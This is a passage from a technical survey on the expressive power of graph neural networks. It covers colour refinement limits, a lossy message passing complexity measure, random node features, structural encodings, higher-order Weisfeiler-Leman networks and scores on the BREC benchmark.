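This is consistent with the result of Xu and colleagues that one layer can simulate one round. Their update function needs only local information because it can use a full description of the neighbourhood, such as "colour 3 with neighbours 1, 2 and 2", as the new name. But these names get longer in every round and can need on the order of $m$ bits. Replacing them with short names requires a table that gives each description a different name, and the nodes can build such a table only by comparing descriptions across the whole graph.

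Morris and colleagues store the table in weights chosen for each graph, while Aamand and colleagues avoid the table by accepting a small chance of error. The lower bound does not cover networks that may err, because two people with shared random bits can check whether two strings of any length are equal by exchanging a constant number of bits if they accept occasional mistakes.

Cui and colleagues also describe a network that nearly matches the bound, with order $D + m/w$ layers. It sends all neighbourhood descriptions along a tree to one node, which sorts them, uses each description's rank as its new name, and sends the names back. If a virtual node does the sorting, order $\Delta/w$ layers are enough, where $\Delta$ is the largest degree. The lower bound matters little in practice for small graphs. For a molecule with 30 atoms, $n/\log n$ is about 6, and ordinary networks are much wider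 than that.

### Colour refinement with lost messages

Kemper and colleagues wanted a measure that reflects both the impossibility results of colour refinement and the gradual loss of information with distance. They modified colour refinement so that messages can disappear. In each round, each message to node $v$, including $v$'s own previous colour, is kept with probability $1/(d_v + 1)$, where $d_v$ is the degree of $v$. The final colour of a node is therefore random.

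The message passing complexity of a task $f$ at node $v$ is

$$\mathrm{MPC}(f_v, G) = -\log \Pr\big[\text{the lossy colour of } v \text{ after } L \text{ rounds determines } f_v(G)\big].$$

If colour refinement cannot solve the task even without losses, the probability is 0 and the complexity is infinite. Under-reaching also makes it infinite. Otherwise there is some chance that no message disappears, so the complexity is finite. If the answer depends on the features of a node $u$, the complexity is at least $-\log$ of the probability that a random walk from $v$ is at $u$ after $L$ steps. This is much like the graph factor in the bound of Di Giovanni and colleagues.

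For architectures that add nodes or edges, Kemper and colleagues ran the lossy procedure on the enlarged graph. They compared standard networks with four other models: a GCN with a virtual node; GSN, which uses pattern counts; FragNet, which adds a node for every ring; and CIN, which passes messages between nodes, edges and rings.

**Keeping a feature.** In the simplest test, each node had one of ten labels, and the network had to output a node's own label after $L$ layers. The graphs were random, with 50 nodes and three neighbours per node. Colour refinement solves this task at any depth, but the complexity grows at least in proportion to $L$. After training on 2,000 graphs, most models became less accurate with depth, in exactly the order that the complexity predicts. GraphSAGE and CIN kept perfect accuracy because they process a node's own vector separately from the incoming messages,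 and the complexity measure doesn't account for this separation.

**Passing a feature over a distance.** The next test marked a target node $v$ and gave a source node $u$ at distance $D$ one of ten labels that appeared nowhere else. The network had to output this label at $v$. All models had five layers, so the label could reach $v$ from any distance up to 5. At distance 5, every model failed except the GCN with a virtual node. GSN, FragNet and CIN failed even though they can separate more graphs than that GCN.

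With three neighbours per node, each message survives with probability 1/4. If a single path of five edges joins $u$ and $v$, the label arrives with probability 1/1,024, a complexity of 6.9. Through the virtual node, which has 50 neighbours, the label arrives within two layers with probability about $1/50 \cdot 1/5 = 1/250$, a complexity of 5.5.

The general theorem is less informative here. It shows that the complexity is at most $2\log n$ with a virtual node and at least $D \log r$ without one, on large enough graphs with $r$ neighbours per node. For 50 nodes and distance 5, these bounds are 7.8 and 5.5, so they do not show which complexity is lower. The simulated values, which count every route through the five layers, show a clear advantage for the virtual node. Smaller distances also required fewer training examples, and the results were similar on the graphs of real peptides.

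The last test used random graphs with 50 nodes and $r = 4$ neighbours per node, in which each node had a unique label. One node lay on a ring of length $s$, and the network had to list the labels on that ring. Kemper and colleagues derive a complexity of at least $s \log r$ for standard networks, at most $\lceil s/2 \rceil \log(r+1)$ for GSN, and of order $\log(sr)$ for FragNet and CIN. For a ring of five nodes, the complexity is at least 6.9 for standard networks, at most 4.8 for GSN, and at most 3.4 for FragNet. Models with lower complexity were more accurate.

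The proof for standard networks assumes that a message must travel all the way round the ring. With unique labels, a node can instead combine two messages that have each travelled about halfway. Together, these messages still cross every edge of the ring, so the estimate changes little.

Kemper and colleagues then compared the complexity of recognising six-atom rings in the ZINC molecules with the error on the usual ZINC task, predicting a solubility score that depends partly on rings.

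| Model | Complexity of the ring task | Error on ZINC |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 7.3 | 0.53 |
| GraphSAGE | 7.3 | 0.40 |
| GCN | 7.3 | 0.37 |
| GSN | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| FragNet | 3.2 | 0.078 |
| CIN | 2.9 | 0.077 |

Colour refinement already separates almost all graphs in ZINC, so the ability to separate more graphs cannot explain the lower errors of the last three models. Their direct access to rings is a more plausible reason. The measure does not explain the differences among the first three, which have the same complexity but errors ranging from 0.37 to 0.53.

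The measure ignores how a network aggregates, what its update functions compute and how well it trains. The survival probability $1/(d_v+1)$ suits a mean better than a sum, because a sum does not weaken a message when other neighbours are present. Attention does not fit the definition, although Kemper and colleagues found similar trends for common attention networks. Exact values are hard to compute for complicated tasks, and the function behind a real data set is usually unknown, so the measure has to be computed on a simpler substitute such as the ring task. Kemper and colleagues recommend it for comparing architectures and tasks, and warn against using a single value to judge whether a network can solve a task.

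### Whether real benchmarks need distant information

The peptide graphs in these tests come from the Long-Range Graph Benchmark, which Vijay Prakash Dwivedi and colleagues published in 2022 as a set of tasks that should require information from distant nodes. In the first results, graph transformers clearly beat message-passing networks, which seemed to confirm that message-passing networks had trouble using information from far away.

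In 2023, Jan Tönshoff and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Where Did the Gap Go?* and found that much of the gap came from poorly chosen training settings. With ordinary tuning, a plain GCN's score on Peptides-func rose from 0.593 to 0.686, ahead of GPS, but GPS kept its lead on the two collections of image segments. The peptide scores therefore give no evidence that message passing fails over long distances, although Kemper and colleagues' artificial task on the same graphs becomes harder with distance.

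*Position* (2026) goes further and questions whether over-squashing matters in practice at all. It reports experiments in which methods against over-squashing did not consistently improve accuracy. These results concern the benchmarks people use and are compatible with the failures on trees and rings, where the task is designed to depend on a distant node.

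## Identifiers, random features and added structure

Message passing cannot separate a hexagon from two triangles if all their nodes start out alike, but it can if the nodes are numbered. Suppose the hexagon's nodes are numbered 1 to 6 in order around the ring, and the triangles' nodes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6. In each round, every node replaces its number with the smallest among its own and its neighbours'.

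| | Hexagon | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 |
| After round 1 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 1, 1 and 4, 4, 4 |
| After round 2 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 and 4, 4, 4 |
| After round 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 and 4, 4, 4 |

A readout then compares the largest and the smallest value. After enough rounds, they agree exactly when the graph is connected.

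After two rounds, one node of the hexagon still holds a 2, so a network with two layers would wrongly classify the hexagon as disconnected. The smallest number takes as many rounds to reach every node as there are edges between its node and the farthest one, so no fixed number of layers is enough for graphs of every size. Loukas's lower bounds on depth times width still apply, since they already assume that every node has an identifier.

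Here the final answer is the same for every numbering, but the architecture no longer guarantees this. If the network stops after one round and adds up the values, the hexagon above gives 12, but it gives 10 if its nodes are numbered 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6 around the ring.

### Answers that must not depend on the numbering

Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026), in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, studied networks whose nodes receive distinct real numbers as identifiers, but whose answers don't depend on which numbers are used. The networks answer yes-or-no questions about single nodes, without a readout, and the same network must work on graphs of every size. A positive output means yes, and any other output means no.

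Identifiers make even maximum aggregation more expressive. A node can collect the largest and smallest identifiers among its neighbours, and their difference is positive exactly when it has at least two neighbours. Without identifiers, maximum aggregation cannot determine whether a node has at least two neighbours. With ReLU updates, this method does not extend to testing whether at least two neighbours are red, but it does if the network can also use sigmoid functions.

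Even when each node has a unique number as its identifier, a message-passing network with sum aggregation and continuous update functions cannot decide whether a node lies on a triangle if its answer must be the same for every choice of identifiers. Suppose a network gives a positive output, meaning yes, for the nodes of a triangle with identifiers 1, 2, 3. If the nodes of a hexagon are numbered 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 around the ring, each node receives the same messages as the triangle node with the same number, so it gets the same positive output. Changing the second 1, 2, 3 to 1.001, 2.001, 3.001 makes all six identifiers distinct, and if the change is small enough, the outputs stay positive because the network is continuous. Since the answer may not depend on the identifiers, the network must output yes on every hexagon, which is wrong because a hexagon contains no triangle.

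The argument works in one direction only, because an output of exactly zero can become positive after a tiny change. Take a triangle with one red node and a hexagon with two red nodes opposite each other, and let $u$ be a node that is not red. Colour refinement gives $u$ the same colours in both graphs. In each graph, $u$ has one red neighbour, and its other neighbour also has a red neighbour. These are the same red node in the triangle but different ones in the hexagon. A network can subtract one red node's identifier from the other's and answer yes if the absolute difference is positive. Identifiers therefore let it answer yes for the hexagon and no for the triangle. Soeteman and colleagues prove that identifiers add nothing to continuous networks whose output must always be clearly positive or clearly negative.

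If update functions may be discontinuous, sum networks can decide every property that depends only on the part of the graph within a fixed distance of a node, including whether the node lies on a triangle. Continuous functions are also enough if any two identifiers differ by at least some fixed amount, as whole numbers do, because an identifier then cannot change by a small step such as from 1 to 1.001. The theorem about triangles therefore applies only when identifiers can be arbitrarily close together. Networks with maximum aggregation still cannot decide whether a node has an even number of neighbours, whatever their update functions.

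Soeteman and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can determine in general whether a network's answers are independent of the identifiers. For ordinary trained networks, practitioners can encourage this independence in training and test for it on examples.

### Random features

Drawing new random values every time a network runs can discourage it from relying on a particular numbering. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2020) did this with GIN in *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks*. Only repetitions among the values are informative. After three layers, a node's vector can record the values at the ends of all three-step walks from it. Such a walk returns to its start only by going round a triangle, so if the node's own value is among those recorded, the node probably lies on a triangle.

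Two nodes can also share a value by chance. The experiments used 100 possible values. In a graph with three neighbours per node, up to 12 nodes lie three steps away from a given node, and with 12 the chance that at least one has the same value is about 11%. Using more possible values makes this rarer, and their number does not have to grow with the graph because only matches between nearby nodes matter. Sato and colleagues prove that, for graphs of bounded degree and any fixed distance, one network can recognise any set of local structures with high probability on graphs of every size.

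In one experiment, networks were trained on random graphs with 20 nodes and three neighbours per node to predict which nodes lie on a triangle. The score is the probability that the network ranks a random node on a triangle above a random node not on one, so guessing gives 0.5. GIN scored 0.500, as it must on regular graphs, and GIN with random features scored 0.908. On graphs with 100 nodes, GIN with random features scored 0.926. On three collections of molecules and proteins, random features changed the scores by less than 0.01.

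Randomness also helps with problems that require choosing some nodes from a group of identical ones. A dominating set is a set of nodes such that every other node has a neighbour in it. In a complete graph, a single node is enough, but a deterministic network gives all nodes the same vector and so picks either all of them or none. For graphs with at most three neighbours per node, the best guarantee without random features is a set at most 4 times as large as the smallest one. With random features, the factor falls to $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 \approx 2.08$ plus an arbitrarily small amount, with high probability.

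Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, extended the result from local structures to all functions on graphs of limited size. Let $f$ be any invariant function on graphs with at most $n$ nodes. For every $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$, there is a message-passing network with random features and a readout in each layer whose random output $X(G)$ satisfies

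$$\Pr\big(|X(G) - f(G)| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

for each of these graphs $G$.

The proof uses the two-variable logic C2. With high probability, the random features give every node a different colour. A C2 sentence can then describe the whole graph by stating that each colour occurs exactly once and, for every two colours, whether an edge joins their nodes. Each statement needs only two variables. By the theorem of Barceló and colleagues, a network can evaluate the sentence. Since there are finitely many graphs with at most $n$ nodes, one network can recognise them all and return the right value for each. This network depends on $n$ and may be enormous. The recurrent networks of Rosenbluth and Grohe, by contrast, use random values to compute functions on graphs of every size.

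A single run of such a network is not invariant, but the probability distribution of its output is, because renumbering the nodes does not change the distribution of the random features. *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* (Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber, 2026) proves universality in this sense for a specific architecture, in which each node combines its neighbours' messages with a sum over the whole graph and all the functions involved are feed-forward networks. The theorem covers directed graphs of a fixed size with possibly unbounded features on nodes and edges. For smooth functions on bounded features, the paper also bounds the depth and the number of weights required.

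### Learning with random features

Abboud and colleagues tested their theorem on 600 pairs of graphs that colour refinement cannot separate. As in Bianchi and Lachi's test of pooling, one graph in each pair encodes a satisfiable logical formula and the other an unsatisfiable one. A plain GCN gives both graphs the same output, so it is right half the time. Abboud and colleagues compared it with a GCN given random features and with a network that keeps a vector for every set of three nodes.

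| Network | Accuracy | Training until best result |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 50% | – |
| GCN with random features | 96.6% to 98.0% | more than 100 passes through the data |
| Network on sets of three nodes | 99.7% | about 10 passes |

The range covers four distributions for the random values. Training was slower with random features because the network had to use the values to detect structure while learning to ignore their size. The results were also sensitive to the learning rate and activation function. The GCN with random features needs less memory, however. On a graph with 50 nodes, it keeps 50 vectors of 64 numbers, or 3,200 numbers in total. The other network keeps one vector for each of the 19,600 sets of three nodes, or 1,254,400 numbers.

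In a second experiment, Abboud and colleagues changed half of the pairs so that colour refinement could separate them. A GCN whose starting vectors were entirely random scored below 60% on the changed pairs because the random values had replaced the features that marked each node's type. When half the entries were random and the other half gave the node's type, the network solved both kinds of pair perfectly.

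Random values also make it easier for a network to memorise the training data. Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, therefore added a training penalty that pushes the network towards equivariance, and report better generalisation and faster training. *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), from the same group, reports that networks overfit to identifiers and that training for invariance often but not always improves results on new graphs.

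Another remedy is to run the network several times with new random features and average the outputs. Gonon and colleagues prove that such averages remain universal and are biased towards equivariance. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as much computation.

Randomness can also come from the order in which a network reads the graph. Some networks sample random walks and process them as sequences. Ito, Koutra and Wiens (2025) prove in *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* that, without additional encodings of position, even the full collection of walks up to a sufficient length separates only what message passing separates. They replace the walks with random depth-first searches, each of which visits every node but misses some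 edges. Their bound implies that 23 searches cover every edge with 95% probability in a connected graph with 30 nodes, 36 edges and at most four neighbours per node. The search-based networks can approximate any continuous function on sparse graphs of bounded degree, given a sufficiently powerful sequence model and encodings that mark which nodes in the sequence are joined by an edge.

### Counts, distances and eigenvectors

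Unlike random values, features computed from the graph's structure can preserve invariance. For example, the number of triangles at each node separates the hexagon from the two triangles. Other structural features can separate that pair but fail to separate a harder pair.

The two graphs in the standard hard pair have 16 nodes each. In the 4×4 rook's graph, the nodes are the squares of a 4×4 board, and an edge joins two squares if a rook can move from one to the other. In the Shrikhande graph, the nodes lie on a 4×4 grid whose rows and columns wrap around. Each node is joined to the nodes next to it in its row, in its column and along one diagonal direction, which is the same for every node. In both graphs, every node has six neighbours, and any two nodes, adjacent or not, have exactly two neighbours in common.

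| | Shrikhande graph | Rook's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles at each node | 6 | 6 |
| Nodes at distance 1 and 2 | 6 and 9 | 6 and 9 |
| Resistance between neighbours | 5/16 ohm | 5/16 ohm |
| Resistance between other nodes | 3/8 ohm | 3/8 ohm |
| Eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix | 6, 2 (6 times), −2 (9 times) | 6, 2 (6 times), −2 (9 times) |
| Probability that a random walk returns after 3 steps | 1/18 | 1/18 |
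| Edges among a node's neighbours | one ring of six | two triangles |
| Cliques of four nodes | 0 | 8 |

Distances do not distinguish these two graphs, even though they identify cut nodes and cut edges. The colouring rule of Zhang, Luo and colleagues gives all 32 nodes the same colour with either kind of distance. Counting cycles of up to seven nodes also fails, because the two graphs have the same number of each length. Counting cliques of four nodes works, since every node of the rook's graph lies on two of them, one in its row and one in its column. Which graphs a network that relies on counts can distinguish therefore depends on the patterns it counts.

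Spectral encodings come from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix or a related matrix. The eigenvalues separate the hexagon from the triangles but not this pair. Eigenvectors contain more information, but they are not unique. Reversing an eigenvector's sign gives another valid eigenvector, and when an eigenvalue occurs six times, there are infinitely many valid ways to choose its six eigenvectors. If a network uses their entries directly as node features, its output can depend on that choice, as it can depend on identifiers.

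### Subgraphs and tuples

Subgraph networks give each node information about the edges around it. In the table, the neighbours of a node form a hexagon in one graph and two triangles in the other, so a network that can recognise this difference can distinguish the graphs from one-step neighbourhoods alone. But in practice, the network that processes each neighbourhood is often itself a message-passing network, which cannot distinguish a hexagon from two triangles. Including the central node does not help, because it has an edge to every other node in the neighbourhood.

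In their theorem on subgraph networks for graphs with short cycles, Chen and colleagues assume an inner function that can tell non-isomorphic neighbourhoods apart. They note that this is reasonable for small neighbourhoods or sparse graphs. In a dense graph, a neighbourhood can be almost as large as the whole graph, and telling neighbourhoods apart is then about as hard as telling whole graphs apart. In the 16-node rook's graph, for example, every node is within two steps of every other.

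Marking one node in each copy of the graph does not separate the pair either. In both graphs, each of the marked node's six neighbours has two neighbours among the six and three among the other nine nodes. Each of those nine has two neighbours among the six and four among the nine. Message passing therefore gives the same result in every copy of both graphs.

Morris and colleagues introduced networks on $k$-tuples along with their proof of the limit. These networks keep a vector for every group of $k$ nodes and imitate higher levels of the Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy. *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman* (Yang, 2026) describes a version of the hierarchy in which every ordered $k$-tuple starts with a colour that records which of its nodes are equal and which are adjacent. In each round, the tuple collects, for each position, the colours of all tuples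 formed by replacing the node in that position with any node of the graph. Pairs separate no more graphs than colour refinement does, so triples are the first to separate more.

A procedure on pairs has the same power as the one on triples and needs less memory. For each pair $(u, v)$, it goes through every node $w$ and collects the colours of $(u, w)$ and $(w, v)$ together. Two adjacent nodes have one common neighbour in the triangles and none in the hexagon, so the procedure distinguishes the graphs after one round.

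On the Shrikhande and rook's graphs, the procedure never changes the colours that the pairs start with. For any two adjacent nodes $u$ and $v$, the other 14 nodes consist of 2 adjacent to both, 3 adjacent only to $u$, 3 adjacent only to $v$ and 6 adjacent to neither. For two distinct non-adjacent nodes, the numbers are 2, 4, 4 and 4. These numbers depend only on whether the two nodes are adjacent and are the same in both graphs, so the procedure cannot separate the graphs. For the same reason, copies with marked nodes cannot separate them, even if the copies exchange information.

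Groups of four nodes do separate them, since four variables are enough to express that a graph contains a clique of four. But Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved in 1992 that no fixed $k$ separates all graphs. Storing all $k$-tuples also takes order $n^k$ memory. A graph with 1,000 nodes has a billion ordered triples, which would fill 256 gigabytes if each were stored as 64 numbers of 32 bits.

Versions that need less computation can lose the advantage. In the experiment with logical formulas, Abboud and colleagues tried a network that kept only triples whose nodes form a connected subgraph. It scored 50%, because the graphs in each pair differ only in the disconnected triples. Another network, PPGN, works on pairs and in theory has the same power as networks that use all triples, but it also scored 50%. Abboud and colleagues could not improve this score by tuning, so the failure was in training.

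Yang instead applies the procedure for triples to the line graph, whose nodes are the edges of the original graph, with two nodes adjacent if those edges share an end. If two edges $ab$ and $cd$ have no common end, their only possible common neighbours in the line graph are $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. All four exist exactly when $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ form a clique. Each four-node clique contains six ordered pairs of edges with no common end, so the rook's graph has 48 such pairs with four common neighbours and the Shrikhande graph has none.

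Yang proves that, on connected graphs, this procedure separates every pair of graphs that triples on the original graph separate, except the triangle and the star with three leaves, whose line graphs are both triangles. The more efficient form keeps a colour for every pair of edges, which means 2,304 colours for each of these 16-node graphs, compared with 256 for pairs of nodes. It also fails to separate some pairs of graphs, including a pair built from combinatorial designs on 13 points that groups of four nodes do separate.

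### Whether these networks go beyond message passing

Researchers often describe these architectures as going "beyond message passing". Veličković (2022), in *Message Passing All the Way Up*, objects to the phrase, especially in teaching, and proposes "augmented message passing" instead. The argument is that most of these architectures still send messages between pairs of nodes, but on a different graph:

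- Structural features and identifiers change only the starting vectors.
- Graph transformers add edges between all nodes.
- Subgraph networks copy every node once for each subgraph and join the copies of the same node.
- Networks that use rings or cliques add a node for each one and join it to its members.
- Networks on tuples turn each tuple into a node.

A network that makes one copy of the hexagon for each node, with that node marked, becomes message passing on a graph of 36 nodes. Each node is joined to its two neighbours in its own copy and to its five counterparts in the others. Colour refinement still limits message passing on this larger graph, and the extra power comes from the marks and the added nodes. Veličković acknowledges that translating networks into message passing in this way is awkward when they multiply large matrices indexed by pairs of nodes, and that it is not always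 the most practical way to implement a method.

Describing augmented methods as message passing on a new graph can also hide useful distinctions. Navuluru and colleagues compare augmented message passing with their own layer equation, which specifies separately which objects have vectors, where information moves and what that information is. In that notation, connecting all nodes and creating a vector for each triple are different changes.

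### The dispute over preprocessing

If the additional power comes from changing the graph, the computation needed to change it matters. Cui and colleagues argue that preprocessing should not take more computation than the task itself, since it might otherwise solve the task before the network starts. They apply this limit to two kinds of added structure.

For any level of the Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy, pattern counts can distinguish graphs that the level cannot, provided the list of patterns is unrestricted. But deciding whether one graph contains another as a subgraph is NP-complete, and counting the copies is harder still. The counts are meant to distinguish non-isomorphic graphs, a task not known to be that hard.

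Computing resistance distances for all pairs of nodes takes at least order $n^2$ time. On sparse graphs, a depth-first search finds every cut node and cut edge in far less time. The resistances also make the remaining task almost trivial, since an edge is a cut edge exactly when the resistance between its ends is 1 ohm, because the current then has no other route. Cui and colleagues trained a classifier with a single adjustable threshold, using 200 random graphs of 20 to 100 nodes split into training, validation and test sets. It found the cut edges of every test graph without error, as did Graphormer-GD, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues had designed for this task. For cut nodes, a version of Graphormer-GD restricted to each node and its neighbours classified every node correctly in 99.5% of the test graphs.

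Graphormer-GD's perfect scores on cut edges are therefore weak evidence for its architecture. This does not refute the theorem of Zhang, Luo and colleagues, which assumes that the network receives the distances. Cui and colleagues object to counting the distances as part of the network's own power. They say that networks with plain identifiers, which take only order $n$ time to assign, can also detect cut edges. Known distributed algorithms find all cut edges in a number of rounds proportional to the graph's diameter.

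Veličković concedes much of this by describing added features as a way to compute part of the answer in advance. One reply to the hardness argument is that the NP-completeness result concerns patterns of any size, while practical networks use a short list of small ones. Checking every set of four nodes for cliques takes order $n^4$ time, which is polynomial, and a network on 4-tuples needs memory of the same order.

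The rule also requires knowing how hard the task is. A fast exact algorithm exists for finding cut edges, so it is easy to tell when preprocessing has already solved that task. No such algorithm is known for predicting from a molecule's graph whether it is toxic. Ring counts may make that prediction easier, but they do not determine the answer.

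## What tests on synthetic and real graphs show

Random values, added structure and larger groups of nodes let networks separate graphs that colour refinement cannot. Researchers build graphs that colour refinement cannot tell apart to test whether trained networks use this power. They also count how often colour refinement fails on real collections of graphs to see whether ordinary tasks need it.

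### Test sets built to defeat colour refinement

A circular skip-link (CSL) graph is a ring with extra edges that join each node to the one a fixed number of steps further round. Every node has four neighbours, so message passing gives all such graphs of the same size the same output, even when their structures differ. On a ring of 41 nodes, for example, skips of two steps turn any three consecutive nodes into a triangle, while skips of three steps create no triangles. The CSL test set contains ten of these 41-node graphs, each in 15 renumbered copies. The network has to identify which of the ten graphs each copy comes from, and plain message passing can do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy.

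Abboud and colleagues tested random features on EXP, a set of 600 pairs of graphs. The two graphs in each pair have different cores and an identical second component that only adds noise. According to *Enhancing GNNs with Architecture-Agnostic Graph Transformations* (2024), there are only three substantially different pairs of cores, and many recent networks score close to 100%.

SR25 is harder. It contains 15 strongly regular graphs with 25 nodes. Every node has 12 neighbours, any two adjacent nodes have 5 neighbours in common, and any two non-adjacent nodes have 6. Networks that imitate the colouring of triples cannot tell any of these graphs apart, just as they cannot tell the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. Most methods score 6.7% (1 in 15), and a few score 100%.

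The graphs in each of these sets all come from one method, so they are about equally hard to tell apart, and a network tends to fail on all of them or none. *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (Wang and Zhang, 2023) therefore introduced BREC, which has 400 pairs of graphs. The graphs have 10 to 198 nodes, and colour refinement cannot distinguish the two graphs in any pair.

| Group | Pairs | Origin | Pairs that the colouring of triples separates |
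|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | exhaustive search among small non-regular graphs | 60 |
| Regular | 140 | 50 simple regular pairs, 90 strongly regular or similar | 50 |
| Extension | 100 | examples that set apart four ways of extending message passing | 100 |
| CFI | 100 | the construction of Cai, Fürer and Immerman | 60 |

The CFI construction builds two graphs from a base graph by replacing each node with a small gadget and each edge with a pair of parallel connections. It then crosses one pair in the second graph. Renumbering the nodes inside a gadget moves the crossing to a different edge, so a procedure that examines only a few nodes at a time cannot locate it.

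### Deciding whether two outputs differ

The theorems guarantee only that some weights give the two graphs in a pair different outputs, so Wang and Zhang train a new network for each pair, with a loss that pushes the two output vectors to point in different directions. Rounding errors also produce small differences, so they must then decide whether the outputs really differ. Earlier tests counted outputs as different if the gap between them exceeded a fixed threshold, such as 0.0001.

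BREC compares the difference with the size of the fluctuations instead. It renumbers both graphs $q$ times and records the difference between the outputs each time. If the output is a single number, the test statistic is

$$T^2 = \frac{q \cdot (\text{mean difference})^2}{\text{variance of the differences}},$$

and longer outputs use the corresponding formula for vectors, Hotelling's test. With ten renumberings, the threshold at the 5% level is about 5.1. If the differences average 0.000001 with a standard deviation of 0.0000001, $T^2$ is 1,000 and the pair counts as separated, although a threshold of 0.0001 would miss it. If they average 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.01, $T^2$ is 0.1 and the pair does not count, although the difference exceeds the fixed threshold.

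The network must also pass a check that replaces the second graph with a copy of the first with its nodes renumbered. The test must find no difference between the two. This check makes it possible to score networks that use random values, which can return different outputs for the same graph.

Training one network per pair takes a lot of computation. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) reports results for only the first 260 pairs, because highly symmetric graphs made the full set too slow to run. A new readout on its own separated 56 of them.

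### Scores on BREC

Wang and Zhang tested 16 networks and seven procedures without trained parts. The table shows some of their results along with newer ones from 2026.

| Method | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graphormer | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 |
| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
| GSN | 60 | 99 | 95 | 0 | 254 |
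| I²-GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |
| Four graph invariants, no network | 60 | 120 | 100 | 12 | 292 |
| FloydNet on pairs of nodes | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| FloydNet on triples | 60 | 140 | 100 | 80 | 380 |
| FloydNet on groups of four | 60 | 140 | 100 | 99 | 399 |

The theorem implies that GIN, like every plain message-passing network, must score 0. Graphormer does little better because it relies on shortest-path distances, which give no information beyond adjacency when all nodes are within two steps of one another.

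The highest scores come from *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026). Its network follows the colouring procedure on pairs of nodes, but uses vectors instead of colours and combines them with attention. In theory it can separate only graphs that the colouring of triples also separates, and in the tests it separated the same 270 pairs of graphs. The larger versions also matched the corresponding colouring procedures on every pair.

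PPGN has the same theoretical power as the network on pairs but distinguished only 23 CFI pairs instead of 60. Wang and Zhang attribute this to the size of the CFI graphs, which need many rounds, though they found that adding layers did not consistently help. For BREC, Yu and colleagues used 32 layers, vectors of two numbers and 64-bit arithmetic, and removed the feed-forward parts of the layers. This design suits the test better than it would most other tasks.

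The version on groups of four is also far from practical. A graph with 198 nodes has 1.5 billion ordered groups of four, and each layer combines each group with 198 candidates, which makes about 300 billion combinations. Yu and colleagues describe their implementation as a proof of concept.

Networks that examine small neighbourhoods, by contrast, do well on regular graphs and badly on CFI graphs, where the difference between the two graphs in a pair is spread over the whole graph. An exact comparison of two-step neighbourhoods separates 138 of the regular pairs and none of the CFI pairs. Adding precomputed neighbourhood features to the version of FloydNet that works on pairs of nodes raised the total number of graph pairs it separated from 270 to 326.

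A high score does not require learning at all. von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026), in *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, separated 292 pairs with four numbers per graph:

- the radius, which is the smallest distance within which some node can reach all the others;
- the mean commute time, the average number of steps that a random walk takes from one node to another and back, which is proportional to the average resistance distance;
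- the magnitude, which depends on all the distances in the graph;
- the analytic torsion, which depends on the eigenvalues of matrices for the nodes, edges and larger cliques.

Distances and eigenvalues also fail to separate some graphs. *CLEARMIND* (2026) proves that its features, derived from electrical resistance, have the same eigenvalues on any two distance-regular graphs with the same parameters. Many of the hard regular pairs are of this kind. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a single message-passing layer with distance features separated most of the easier pairs, those that the colouring of triples can separate but colour refinement cannot.

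### How often the limit binds

László Babai, Paul Erdős and Stanley Selkow proved in 1980 that a procedure even simpler than colour refinement identifies almost all large random graphs. Suppose each pair of nodes has an edge with probability 1/2. In a large enough graph, the $3\log_2 n$ or so nodes with the highest degrees almost always have different degrees, so the first round of colour refinement gives each of them a unique colour. After the second round, the colour of every other node records which of these high-degree nodes are its neighbours. Two given nodes have the same high-degree neighbours with probability about $1/n^3$, and there are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs of nodes, so almost always every node has a different colour. The third round records which colours are adjacent, and this determines the whole graph.

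The proof does not cover molecules and social networks, because they are sparser and more repetitive. Following a 2022 analysis by Markus Zopf, Kemper and colleagues therefore ran colour refinement on common benchmarks and counted the graphs whose colouring differs from that of every non-isomorphic graph in the same collection.

| Collection | Content | Graphs with a colouring of their own |
|---|---|---|
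| Reddit-Binary | discussion threads | 100% |
| Peptides | molecules | 100% |
| MUTAG | molecules | 100% |
| ENZYMES | proteins | 100% |
| PROTEINS | proteins | 100% |
| ZINC, subset | molecules | 100% |
| ZINC, full | molecules | more than 99.99% |

The full ZINC collection has about 250,000 molecules, so the colouring leaves fewer than 25 of them undecided. The figure for MUTAG is less impressive because its 188 molecules form only 17,578 pairs.

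These shares do not separate the contribution of node features from that of edges, except on Reddit-Binary, which has no node features and whose threads differ enough in structure alone to be told apart. In molecules, atom types can break ties that the bonds leave. Decalin and bicyclopentyl have the same colours in every round, but if one junction carbon in each is replaced with nitrogen, colour refinement distinguishes them in the third round. In the molecule made from bicyclopentyl, two of the carbons two bonds from the nitrogen are bonded to each other, while in the one made from decalin, each carbon at that distance is bonded to one further away.

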